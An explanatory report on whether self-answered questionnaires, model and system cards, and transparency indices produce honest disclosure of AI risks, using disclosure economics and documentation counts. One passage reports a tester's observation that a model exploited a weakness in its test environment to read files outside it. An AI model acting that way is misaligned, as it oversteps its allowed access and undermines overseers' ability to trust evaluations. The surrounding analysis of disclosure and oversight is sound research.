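# Can self-answered questionnaires produce honest disclosure about AI risks?

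## What a self-answered questionnaire is and what would make its answers honest

A self-answered questionnaire is a fixed set of questions that an organisation answers about its own conduct or products. Governments, investors and app stores rely on such forms because the organisation usually knows more about itself than any outsider does, and because asking costs far less than inspecting. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) fill in similar forms about what their models can do, which tests they ran and what dangers they found, and much of what the public knows about AI risks comes from these answers. But the developers also sell the models, so regulators, customers and investors need to know how far they can trust them to answer honestly. Researchers have gathered evidence on this in AI and, for longer, in environmental reporting, securities law and data protection.

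### Self-assessment and outside checks

In a self-assessment, an organisation answers set questions about its own conduct or products without an outside check, meaning that no one else audits, inspects, measures or reviews the answers.

Standards bodies classify assessments by who does them. Under the usual definitions, given in the reference page *U.S. Conformity Assessment System*, the supplier of a product carries out first-party assessment, a customer carries out second-party assessment, and a body independent of both carries out third-party assessment. These categories don't depend on the type of work. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), an introduction from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines testing as determining an object's characteristics by a specified procedure. Inspection is examining a design, product or process against requirements,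 often with some professional judgement, and an audit is a systematic and documented review of records and other evidence. A manufacturer can test and inspect its own goods. It can also audit itself, since the international standard *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (ISO, 2026) classes an internal audit as first-party work. A developer that writes "we audited our safeguards" may therefore mean that one of its departments reviewed another.

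*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification from evaluation. Verification confirms a particular claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a model or a company. The audits the paper proposes combine the two and give the auditor access to non-public information. But most third parties today work from public information and test the same products that any customer can use.

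Brundage and colleagues give two reasons why a developer's own assessment falls short. Its staff may not foresee every risk, and close-knit teams tend to suppress doubts. The company also profits from releasing the model whose safety it is judging, which puts pressure on safety staff to narrow their scope or sign off early. Outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest but much less access. Still, when British and American government institutes tested models before release, they found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out or promote outside assessments, so their broader case warrants some caution.

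Inspections usually have the backing of a public authority. According to *Monitoring Federal Facility Compliance*, guidance from the US Environmental Protection Agency, most compliance programmes use facility inspections as their main tool. The agency also sends enforceable written requests for information, which officials use to verify whether a site complies with the law. Many of the forms that AI developers complete are not part of any such enforcement system.

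Regulators accept a supplier's word in some settings. Carnahan and Phelps report that a supplier's declaration is generally used where the consequences of a failure are low, where there are suitable penalties, or where there is some way to take bad products off the market. The most capable AI models fit this description badly. OpenAI (2026) rated its own GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, so it is hard to argue that the consequences of a failure would be low. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that people have already downloaded. The remaining condition is suitable penalties, which differ a good deal from one form to the next.

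### The instruments

A model card is a short document in which a developer describes a model's uses, training, tests and limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed one or two pages under nine headings, with test results broken down by groups such as age and sex. Their sample card for a smile detector showed that the model wrongly labelled older men as smiling far more often than it did other groups. They conceded that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its writer, and thought it unlikely that standardisation would soon prevent misleading cards.

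System cards, the longer successors to model cards, cover a model together with its safeguards. Large developers now publish one with each major release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, runs to more than 200 pages, and Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house. System cards have headings instead of questions, and the developer largely chooses the headings. California's SB 53 has begun to limit that choice by requiring developers of frontier models (roughly, the most capable ones) to publish a transparency report before deployment. The report must include the model's intended uses, a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and the role of any third-party evaluators, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*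 (2025) explains that developers may put all this in a model card or system card. A single card can therefore contain both voluntary and compulsory disclosures.

International questionnaires put the same questions to many developers. The main example is the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which grew out of a G7 process and received 25 reports in its first round in 2025. OECD staff check that respondents have answered every question but do not assess the substance of the answers.

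Companies describe their effects on the environment and society in sustainability reports. CDP is a non-profit that began as the Carbon Disclosure Project. On behalf of investors and large buyers, it sends companies a yearly questionnaire about emissions, targets and climate risks, and grades the replies. Some companies pay an outside firm to verify part of their figures, but many do not.

Most companies with shares on US exchanges must use the risk-factor section of their annual report to describe what could make the investment risky. The standard for disclosure is materiality, meaning whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important. The US Supreme Court set out this test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), it added that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. Because the test is based on shareholders'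 interests, harm to other people counts only to the extent that it affects the company through lawsuits, regulation or lost sales, and shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. A small chance of a very large public disaster may therefore matter less under this test than it would to the public.

An impact assessment is a form that an organisation completes before or during a project to identify the project's risks to people. The privacy version has the longest history. US federal agencies have had to complete privacy impact assessments since the E-Government Act of 2002, and European data protection law has required a similar assessment for high-risk uses of personal data since 2018. In both cases, the organisation that wants the project to go ahead also writes the assessment.

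Privacy labels are the shortest of these forms. Apple introduced them in its app store in late 2020, and Google followed in 2022. The developer ticks boxes to report what data an app collects and why, and the store shows a summary to potential users.

### What AI can borrow from older forms

Sustainability and privacy disclosures are useful comparisons mainly because researchers can check them against independent measurements. Monitors in power-plant chimneys record sulphur dioxide whatever the owner writes in its annual report, and a researcher can run an app and record the data it sends. Readers can use these records to establish that an answer was false, which they could not do just by reading it closely. Both kinds of disclosure have also existed long enough to study over time. For example, companies have answered CDP's questions for more than two decades, so researchers can follow the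 same respondents through changes in rules and public attention.

Many AI risks have no equivalent of the chimney monitor. Anthropic's September 2026 card reports a test of whether the model could run a manipulation campaign. A version without safeguards scored in the range that the company associates with one of its risk thresholds. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to have hit its ceiling and the targets were simulated people. These reasons are sensible, but another assessor could have treated the same score as crossing the threshold, and there is no agreed instrument to settle the matter. Anthropic's finding that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon is also a judgement, which the company says it holds with some uncertainty.

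Some questions on an AI form avoid this difficulty. Someone with access to the developer's logs could check whether a test took place, on which version of the model, on what date and with what score. Lessons from pollution reporting and app labels probably apply best to questions about conduct, and least well to questions about the size of a danger. AI systems also change faster than power plants, so an answer needs a date before anyone can judge whether it is correct. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct assessment can become misleading within days or weeks. In a dated log in its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recorded updated evaluations and a new product built on the model, all within September 2026.

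### Four tests of an honest answer

"Honest disclosure" covers four things, and an organisation can achieve some without the others. Participation is whether the organisation answers the questionnaire. Completeness is the share of questions or fields that contain an answer, whatever its quality. Specificity is how far an answer gives facts that someone could check, such as dates, numbers, systems and results. Accuracy is whether the answer matches an independent record or inspection.

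Suppose a form contains the question "Do you test for dangerous capabilities before release?" One developer never returns the form, so it fails on participation, and readers learn nothing about its testing, which may be excellent. Another developer returns the form but leaves this question blank, so it fails on completeness.

A more practised respondent writes, "We take safety seriously and test our models thoroughly in line with best practice." Anyone counting completed fields will record this as a success, but the answer fails on specificity. It is boilerplate, meaning wording so general that it would fit almost any organisation and could hardly be shown false.

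A company might instead reply, "Yes. Between 2 and 13 March our staff ran 140 biology and cybersecurity tasks on the release version, and it stayed below our threshold on every one." This answer gives dates, the number of tasks, the version tested and the result. If the company's logs show that staff ran the tasks on an earlier version and never repeated them, the answer is inaccurate, and its detail made the error possible to find. The boilerplate answer did not expose its author to the risk of being proved wrong in this way.

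Real answers can do well on the first three tests without settling the fourth. Anthropic's card names its thresholds, describes its tests and reports several unwelcome results, including an outside tester's observation that the model had exploited a weakness in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic also says that testing by METR, an independent evaluator, was consistent with its own low-risk assessment for automated AI research. A reader who has only the card must take Anthropic's word for that too.

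The four tests don't show what the respondent knew. Lying is asserting what one believes to be false. Omission is leaving out a fact that the reader would want, and vagueness is choosing words too general to make a specific claim. A respondent may also not know the answer. The false answer about March could be a lie, or a policy officer could have copied the dates from a plan without knowing that the engineers had changed it. A respondent may leave a field empty to hide a bad result or because nobody ran the test. The distinction matters because a fine gives a liar a reason to stop, but it improves an ignorant respondent's answers only if it pushes the organisation to find out, and some facts are expensive to find out.

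Honest errors are fairly common in careful documents. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for the preceding models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Two days later it corrected figures labelled with the wrong model's name, as well as a misstatement of the setting at which one model had performed best. These statements were false, but nothing about them suggests deceit.

Omission is the hardest of these failures to detect when the field has been filled in. A developer might report the 140 tasks on which its model stayed below the threshold and leave out 20 on which it did not. Every sentence would be true, and the answer would look complete and specific. This is selective disclosure, which means reporting favourable or harmless facts without the important unfavourable ones, and it can be detected only by comparing the answer with the whole record. Brundage and colleagues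 call the task of confirming that a company has left out nothing material the "completeness problem". This task is far more demanding than counting filled fields. They place the problem at high levels of assurance, and they consider the top two of their four levels not yet feasible.

A questionnaire can be answered accurately and still be of little use if its questions miss the danger. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a safety standard for coffee pots that covers the cord but not the heating element. A manufacturer could meet the standard and still sell a pot that starts fires.

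No research design can apply all four tests at once. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, searched 32,111 model cards by keyword and found a section on limitations in 17.4% of them. Their method measures completeness across more cards than a human reader could cover, but it cannot show whether any of those limitations is real. Studies of wording can measure specificity, but a liar who invents details would also score well. Comparing answers with measured pollution or recorded app traffic does test accuracy, but only for questions where a measurement exists and for organisations that answered.

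Interviews with the people who fill in questionnaires can help separate ignorance from concealment, although interviews are also self-reports. Field experiments vary the amount of outside checking to see whether the accuracy of answers changes, but they usually cover one industry in one place. Enforcement cases can reveal internal documents that show what a respondent knew when it answered, but only for respondents that an authority chose to pursue.

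## Theory: when it pays to answer truthfully

A respondent that knows the true answer to a question still has to decide whether to give it. Economists have modelled this decision since the early 1980s, usually with a seller who knows more about a product than its buyers do. Their models predict anything from full disclosure to no useful information, depending mainly on whether anyone can check the seller's claims and what buyers conclude when the seller says nothing.

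### The unravelling argument

The most optimistic result comes from *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981). Grossman asked whether a seller without competitors could profit by hiding poor quality. He assumed that buyers can check any claim after the sale at no cost, which rules out lying, but that the seller may reveal as little as it likes.

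In Grossman's example, a seller offers a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many are inside. If the seller promises "at least six apples", a buyer should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the seller promises nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty.

The same reasoning applies to a questionnaire. Suppose five developers have safety grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), each can prove its grade for free, and customers pay according to the grade they expect. If all five stay silent, customers expect the average grade of 3, so the developers with grades 4 and 5 gain by disclosing. Customers then know that the silent developers have grades 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so the developer with grade 3 discloses. The average of the remaining two is 1.5, so the developer with grade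 2 discloses too. Only the worst developer is still silent, and customers can infer its grade from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion, that buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

Grossman's general proof also covers vague statements. It treats each truthful statement as a set of qualities the seller might have, and silence as the set of all possible qualities. Suppose a good seller and a bad seller make the same statement. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they will pay a price between the two products' values. The good seller could earn more by proving its exact quality, so it will abandon the shared statement. Buyers should therefore assume the worst quality consistent with the seller's statement. By this logic, boilerplate about "best practice" should not improve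 readers' opinion of a developer, because a developer that had run hardly any tests could have written it too.

Grossman limited the argument to claims that are easy to communicate and verify. It doesn't cover a doctor who announces "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", because that claim is too vague for anyone to check. If the argument held for every claim, a law against lying would be enough, and rules that compel disclosure would add little.

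For such cases, Grossman considered warranties that pay out on events both sides can observe. A lawyer who cannot prove her skill can agree to take $1,000 if she loses and $10,000 if she wins. Buyers should be suspicious of any seller that offers less than full cover. An AI developer could similarly promise to pay for specified harms, but it could pay no more than its assets are worth, and the worst harms could exceed that amount.

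### Why silence can pay

Disclosure usually costs something. Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, a survey of the accounting literature, restates his 1983 result that when disclosure is costly, firms with sufficiently good news disclose it and the others stay silent, even though investors know that silence means worse news. He considers the most convincing cost to be the loss of proprietary information, which competitors can use.

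In the example of the five developers, suppose that disclosure costs the equivalent of 0.8 of a grade. The developers with grades 5, 4 and 3 still disclose in turn. The developer with grade 2 would be left with 1.2 if it disclosed, which is less than the 1.5 it gets by staying silent alongside the developer with grade 1. If the cost rises to 1.2, the developer with grade 3 stays silent too. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) reports a result from Verrecchia's later work that firms disclose more readily when their information is precise, because withholding precise information does them more damage.

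Silence is ambiguous when disclosure can do harm. A developer might leave a field about biological weapons blank because its results were bad, or because a full answer would help its rivals or people who want to build such weapons. Readers can therefore no longer assume the worst, which makes it easier for developers to hide bad results.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers also withhold information when disclosing it would not affect the firm's future earnings. One explanation, in Verrecchia's summary of this line of work, is that investors may not know whether the manager has the information. Suppose the five grades are equally common, but half of all developers never ran the test that would reveal their grade and cannot prove that they didn't. The silent developers then include the untested ones, whose average grade is 3, and tested ones hiding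 a grade of 1 or 2. Customers should value a silent developer at about 2.6, so a tested developer with grade 2 gains by staying silent, while one with grade 3 still discloses. A form can make bad results harder to hide by asking separately whether the developer ran the test, provided that someone can check the reply.

Both explanations assume that readers draw the right conclusions from silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) examined this assumption with a simple laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then chose an action. The researchers also asked senders what they expected receivers to do, and receivers what they believed about the undisclosed information.

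Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, at least without repeated feedback. Withholding bad news was therefore a sensible response to these receivers, and telling senders about the unravelling argument would probably not have changed their behaviour.

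The unravelling can stop even if only some customers are credulous. In the example of five developers with free disclosure, suppose that half of the customers treat any silent developer as average, with a grade of 3. The other half know that only grades 1 and 2 are silent, and value them at 1.5. Customers then value a silent developer at 2.25 on average, so the developer with grade 2 does better by staying silent.

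Professional analysts may be more sceptical than participants in a laboratory game. But the finding about feedback is worrying for AI questionnaires, because readers may wait years to learn whether a blank field hid a bad result, or never learn at all.

### When nobody can check the claim

Verrecchia distinguishes two kinds of model in which a manager need not reveal everything. In a persuasion game, a manager who expects earnings of exactly $1 per share can announce "at least $1" but cannot announce $2. In a cheap-talk game, the manager can announce $2, because the announcement carries no penalty and nobody can verify it. Unravelling occurs in persuasion games. An answer about the size of an AI danger is closer to cheap talk, because there is no agreed instrument for measuring the danger.

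The standard model of cheap talk comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender knows a fact and sends a message, and a receiver then takes an action that affects both. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only the range in which the truth lies. The receiver can learn more when the two have more similar preferences.

Suppose, for example, that the danger of a model lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely. A regulator wants safeguards exactly as strict as the danger requires, and the developer wants them 0.1 less strict. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual safeguards and the ones it wants. If the regulator believed exact figures, the developer would understate the danger. The regulator would learn to correct for this, and the developer would understate it further, until the regulator could learn nothing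 from exact figures.

However, a questionnaire can still get truthful answers if it offers only two broad options, "low" for dangers up to 0.7 and "high" for anything above. The regulator then sets safeguards at the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.35 or 0.85. A developer whose model is at exactly 0.7 would like safeguards of 0.6, which is equally far from both. Developers below that point prefer to answer "low" and those above it prefer "high", so neither group has a reason to lie.

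How much the regulator can learn depends on the size of the disagreement. If the developer wants safeguards only 0.01 less strict, its answers can convey up to seven levels of danger. If the disagreement is 0.25 or more, its answers convey nothing. Requesting a danger score to two decimal places will therefore not get more information than requesting "low" or "high", unless someone can check the score or the two sides' interests become more closely aligned.

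A second audience can sometimes discourage misleading answers. Verrecchia cites research in which a manager's claims become more credible because investors and competitors react to them differently. Similarly, a developer that plays down its model's abilities to reassure a regulator may disappoint investors who read the same document. Even so, the manager in this research does not reveal everything when the parties interact only once.

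### Enforcement that rewards self-reporting

Regulators can also change how much a violator pays after answering honestly. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models people who can report their own harmful acts to an authority. Anyone who reports pays a fixed sum and avoids inspection. The authority inspects the others with some probability, and each inspection reveals the truth. A violator will report only if the fixed sum is no more than the probability of inspection multiplied by the penalty for concealment.

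With a 5% chance of inspection and a penalty of 40, for example, the fixed sum can be at most 2. If the authority sets it at 2, offenders pay the same on average as they would without the option to report, so nobody has a new reason to offend. But the authority saves money because it does not have to inspect people who have confessed. Offenders who dislike risk also benefit, since they exchange a 5% chance of paying 40 for a certain payment of 2. Hit-and-run laws are similar in that they generally make it a crime for a driver not to report an accident.

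The scheme depends on a credible threat of inspection. If there were no chance of inspection, concealment would carry no penalty, and even a tiny charge for honesty would stop respondents from reporting. Most of the questionnaires that AI developers answer, including the OECD's, are in roughly this position.

Larger penalties can make up for rare inspections only up to a point, because in Kaplow and Shavell's model the penalty cannot exceed what the violator owns. An admission can also cost a company more than the fine. A developer that reports a failed safety test may lose customers or face lawsuits. If those losses exceed the expected penalty for concealment, a reduced fine will not be enough to make it report.

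### A worked model of truth, lies and vagueness

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a person either reports a violation or conceals it. A questionnaire also allows a vague answer. The following model, with invented numbers, illustrates the difference this makes.

A developer has not tested its AI model for dangerous capabilities, and a form asks whether it has. If the developer admits it has not, its payoff is 0. If it falsely answers "yes", it gains *b*, perhaps through extra sales, but an outside check catches the lie with probability *p*, and the developer then loses *F*. The average payoff from lying is therefore *b* − *pF*, so telling the truth is at least as good for the developer when *pF* is at least *b*.

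The developer can also write that it "takes testing very seriously". Some readers will take this for a "yes", so the developer gets a fraction *k* of the benefit, where *k* is between 0 and 1. Nobody can prove the statement false, so there is no penalty and the payoff is *kb*. The table gives the payoffs when *b* = 2, *k* = 0.6 and *p* = 0.05.

| Penalty *F* | Honest "no" | False "yes" | Vague answer | Most profitable answer |
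|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | False "yes" |
| 16 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | False "yes" or vague |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | Vague |
| 80 | 0 | −2 | 1.2 | Vague |

Once the penalty passes 16, the developer switches from lying to giving a vague answer, and no higher penalty will make it tell the truth. A regulator that compared only lying and telling the truth might think a penalty of 40 solved the problem, because both would then yield 0, but the vague answer would still yield 1.2. More frequent checks have the same limitation if they only look for false statements, even if they catch every lie. Higher penalties alone therefore replace lies with boilerplate. Proven falsehoods would disappear, but readers would know no more about the developer's testing than before.

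For the developer to do best by answering truthfully, a vague answer must carry a penalty of at least *kb*, which is 1.2 here, and the penalty for lying must stay high enough that the developer does not go back to lying. A regulator could penalize vagueness by rejecting answers without dates or results and charging for the delay. Readers could achieve something similar by treating every vague answer as a "no", as Grossman's argument assumes buyers do. This would reduce *k* to 0, but the experiment by Jin and colleagues is a reason to doubt that readers will do it without help.

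Kaplow and Shavell's approach suggests a different remedy: making admission more attractive. If the regulator offered leniency worth 1.2 to developers that admitted they had not run the tests, the honest "no" would be worth as much as the vague answer. This would not weaken the incentive to run the tests, because a developer that skipped them could already get 1.2 by being vague. The public would learn which models nobody had tested, but the regulator would have to be lenient towards developers that had neglected testing.

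The model leaves out respondents who do not know the answer. Suppose a policy officer thinks it equally likely that the engineers did or did not run the tests. At a penalty of 40, answering "yes" yields 2 if the answer is true and 0 on average if it is false, so the guess is worth 1. Asking the engineers and then answering truthfully is also worth 1, minus the effort of asking. If a charge of 1.2 has removed the gain from vagueness, the officer will do best to guess. At a penalty of 80, the guess is worth 0, so the officer does better to ask if the effort counts for less than 1. Heavy penalties can therefore improve the answers of uninformed respondents once vagueness brings no gain. Without heavy penalties, a charge on vagueness may produce confident guesses.

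The model also leaves out repeated dealings. Grossman also assumed that the seller would never meet its buyers again, to give the seller the strongest reason to hide bad news. Verrecchia cites later work showing that over several periods, concern for reputation can be enough to make a manager reveal everything. An AI developer caught lying in one system card could lose readers' trust in the next ones too, which in the model amounts to a larger *F*. But a developer could publish boilerplate for years and keep a reputation for never lying, so reputation would discourage vague answers only if readers rewarded developers for being specific.

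## Counts of completed fields in AI model documentation

Economic theory predicts that a developer will leave a field blank when a full answer would harm it more than readers' suspicion of the blank. Researchers can find out which fields those are by counting the ones developers fill in. Counting is easy enough to do for tens of thousands of documents, and several teams have done it for model cards and for the wider public record of AI companies.

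### Model cards on Hugging Face in 2022

Liang and colleagues made the earliest large count, which covers Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish an AI model for others to download. On 1 October 2022, the site held 74,970 models. About 43% had a model card, for a total of 32,111 cards from 6,392 accounts. Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

The researchers identified sections by keyword search. For example, they counted a mention of CO2 as a section on environmental impact. The table compares all model cards with those of the 100 most downloaded models.

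| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers filled in the training section far more often than the sections that might deter users. Concealment is only part of the explanation, because most developers also left out test results, which are often good publicity. Many of the accounts probably belong to people with nothing to sell, who described only how they had trained a model.

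Completion rates for most sections other than training and environmental impact were also falling. The number of models on the site was doubling every 22 weeks, so an influx of less careful publishers could have caused the decline without any existing card getting worse.

Of the 639 completed sections on environmental impact, 542 matched text that two model-building tools insert automatically. Without those 542, the completion rate falls from 2.0% to 0.3%.

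Liang and colleagues also sorted the sentences in the limitations sections by theme. About 30% of these sections discussed the training data and 27% the model itself, for instance that it ignores text beyond a certain length. Disclaimers such as "not intended for production" appeared in 11.6% of the sections overall, but in 89.2% of those for the 100 most downloaded models. Such disclaimers rarely help users predict when a model will fail, though they may protect the developer from blame.

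### The download trial

If fuller cards attracted more users, developers would have a commercial reason to write them. To test whether they do, one of the paper's authors, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. The new cards averaged almost 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The team uploaded 26 in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next, then compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. For comparison, it tracked 92 similar models whose cards it did not change.

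In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. In the first and larger batch, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the comparison models, so the new cards had no visible effect.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within the three weeks after both uploads, and should have reduced downloads of the comparison models as well. The second batch had only 16 models, so a surge of interest in a few of them could have produced much of the difference. The researchers describe the comparison models as a random sample but do not say that they chose the 42 at random.

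Even if the effect is real, it would reward developers for cards that look thorough, whether or not they are correct. The employee presumably had not built the 42 models, and users could not easily check whether the new cards were accurate.

### Newer counts

Hugging Face has since grown to nearly three million models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what a piece of software contains, and the AI version adds fields for training data, limitations and safety risks. An open-source program, not the models' developers, generated each list from the model's public page and scored its completeness out of 100.

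The average score was 54.3, but this overstates how much the developers documented, because the program supplies the basic identifying fields itself and then gives full marks for them. As a result, no list scored below 46.6. Average completeness was only 19.5% in the category that corresponds to the model card. The program found a dataset for 39.4% of models, technical limitations for 16.7% and a safety-risk assessment for 9.8%.

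The program also recorded no performance metrics, intended uses or ethical considerations for any of the 97,940 models. This is hard to believe, since Liang and colleagues had found test scores in more than a thousand cards four years earlier. The program probably failed to extract the information, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction rules may affect which fields appear. The rates for limitations and safety risks could be too low for the same reason.

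The program found descriptions of technical limitations for 49% of models whose developers linked a research paper and named a dataset, compared with 7% of models with neither. Some publishers apparently document most things, while others document almost nothing.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) sampled only 100 Hugging Face cards but graded them more finely. For each of 11 topics, it recorded whether the card gave details, only mentioned the topic or left it out. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and test metrics. About 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% bias and fairness, although often superficially. Only about 20% had anything on interpretability, meaning how to explain the model's outputs or inner workings.

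The 100 cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information. A keyword search can easily miss a section with an unusual name, so the completion rates from 2022 may be too low. In the earlier study, 15.4% of cards had an evaluation section, while more than 90% of cards in this one had test metrics. Missed sections might explain part of this gap. The rest probably comes from the choice of models and the three years between the samples.

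*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 75.2% had fields specifically about safety. But the safety sections often consisted of general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing the test method or the failures observed.

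The researchers measured the depth of each card by counting keywords from a US government list of AI risks. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in this measure, which is further reason to doubt that fuller cards attract users, at least among models that are already well known. The developer mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of the keywords, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. The measure is crude because a card that reports a detailed biological-risk test may contain the same keywords as one that merely mentions the risk.

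The research firm SemiAnalysis used a stricter standard, counting only published test results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarizes a Reuters report on the findings. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match a published safety result to a specific model in 31 cases, or 3.6%, and only nine of those results were available by launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases.

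The nine companies may have run tests and kept the results private. Their 857 releases must also include many minor versions, which few developers anywhere document separately. Without equivalent figures for American or European companies, the study cannot establish that Chinese developers disclose less than others.

| Count | Models | What counted as an answer | Share of models |
|---|---|---|---|
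| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 with cards, 2022 | Keywords for a limitations section | 17.4% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 with cards | Any mention of safety evaluation | About 65% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded open-weight models | Safety-specific fields | 75.2% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 with over 100 downloads | Safety-risk field that a program could extract | 9.8% |
| SemiAnalysis, in China Economic Review | 857 Chinese releases | Published safety result for that model | 3.6% |

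The shares range from 3.6% to 75.2%, mostly because the studies chose different models and counted different things as an answer, so they can't be read as a trend. A regulator could report progress just by switching from the strictest definition of an answer to the loosest.

### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assesses companies instead of individual cards. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models on which others build products. The index covers one flagship model for each company, and companies that submit their own reports choose theirs in consultation with the researchers. The researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about what each company has disclosed, and each "yes" earns one point. In 2025, 34 indicators concerned the resources that went into the model,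 such as data and computing power. Another 30 concerned the model itself, including its risks, and 36 concerned its distribution and use.

Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer. Two researchers score every answer independently and then discuss any disagreement. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions. They sent the draft scores to the companies, which clarified or corrected their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators each. This raised the average score by 9.7 points, almost a quarter of the final figure, so a company's score depends partly on how much effort it puts into responding.

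A company must do more than fill in a field to earn a point. In earlier editions, any clear description of several capabilities could earn the point, even if it was incomplete. Since 2025, the company has had to list the capabilities it specifically optimised the model for in the later stages of training.

Large companies have staff to write documentation, so their gaps are harder to attribute to a lack of effort. Twelve of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition published tests of their models' capabilities. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) had evaluated risks before release and published the results with the model, and only IBM released what outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests. Wan and colleagues note that capability results help to sell a model, whereas risk results may expose a company to lawsuits. Companies earned just 15% of the available points on the properties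 of training data, a subject of copyright litigation. This pattern is close to what the theory of costly disclosure predicts.

However, a company's score depends heavily on the choice of questions. xAI came joint last in the index, with 14 points out of 100. In the same month, Mamirov and colleagues published scores from an automated system that used three language models to grade public documents, and xAI was among the leaders at about 80%. Their scheme gave 45% of the weight to critical risks and safety evaluation, while the index has many questions about data, computing power and business use. The two teams may also have assessed different xAI models. Neither score is a general measure of xAI's openness.

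### What companies disclosed when asked

For the first edition, in 2023, the researchers searched for public information themselves. The ten companies they scored averaged 37. In 2024 they kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit their own reports. Fourteen did, and the average rose to 58.

Much of the rise came from information the companies had not published before. They disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and every company in both editions disclosed some. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, about half of their points came from new information. If every new disclosure earned a point, the average score without them would have been about 41, not far above the 2023 figure.

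The companies could evidently have answered many of these questions all along. Being asked directly probably meant somebody had to look up the answer and get permission to release it. The companies also knew that the researchers would publish a ranking, so the 2024 results don't show how much of the effect came from being asked and how much from being compared with competitors.

### Why the average fell in 2025

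The average dropped to 40.69 in 2025, which looks like a collapse in transparency. But both the companies and the questions had changed. The published scores allow a rough breakdown:

| Companies and year | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 14 companies in the 2024 edition | 58 |
| The nine that were also in the 2025 edition, 2024 scores | About 55 |
| The same nine, 2025 scores | 49.2 |
| All 13 companies in the 2025 edition | 40.7 |

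Scores for the nine companies in both editions fell by about six points on average, which accounts for one-third of the overall drop. The rest came from the change in companies. Five relatively high scorers left, and four low scorers joined: DeepSeek with 32 points, Alibaba with 26, and Midjourney and xAI with 14 each.

Even the fall among the nine is hard to interpret. Anthropic and Mistral submitted their own reports in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to compile reports for them from public sources. Mistral lost 37 points, perhaps partly because it did not submit its own report. The seven companies that reported on themselves in both years fell by less than two points on average, but some of their scores changed much more. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI 14.

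The researchers had also replaced 55 of the 100 indicators and reworked another 36. Many of the reworked questions became stricter, which would lower scores even if companies disclosed as much as before. Others became easier, for example by asking companies to name only their five largest data sources of each kind, or by sometimes giving a point for explaining that a supplier held the information. Nobody can tell from the totals which changes affected scores more.

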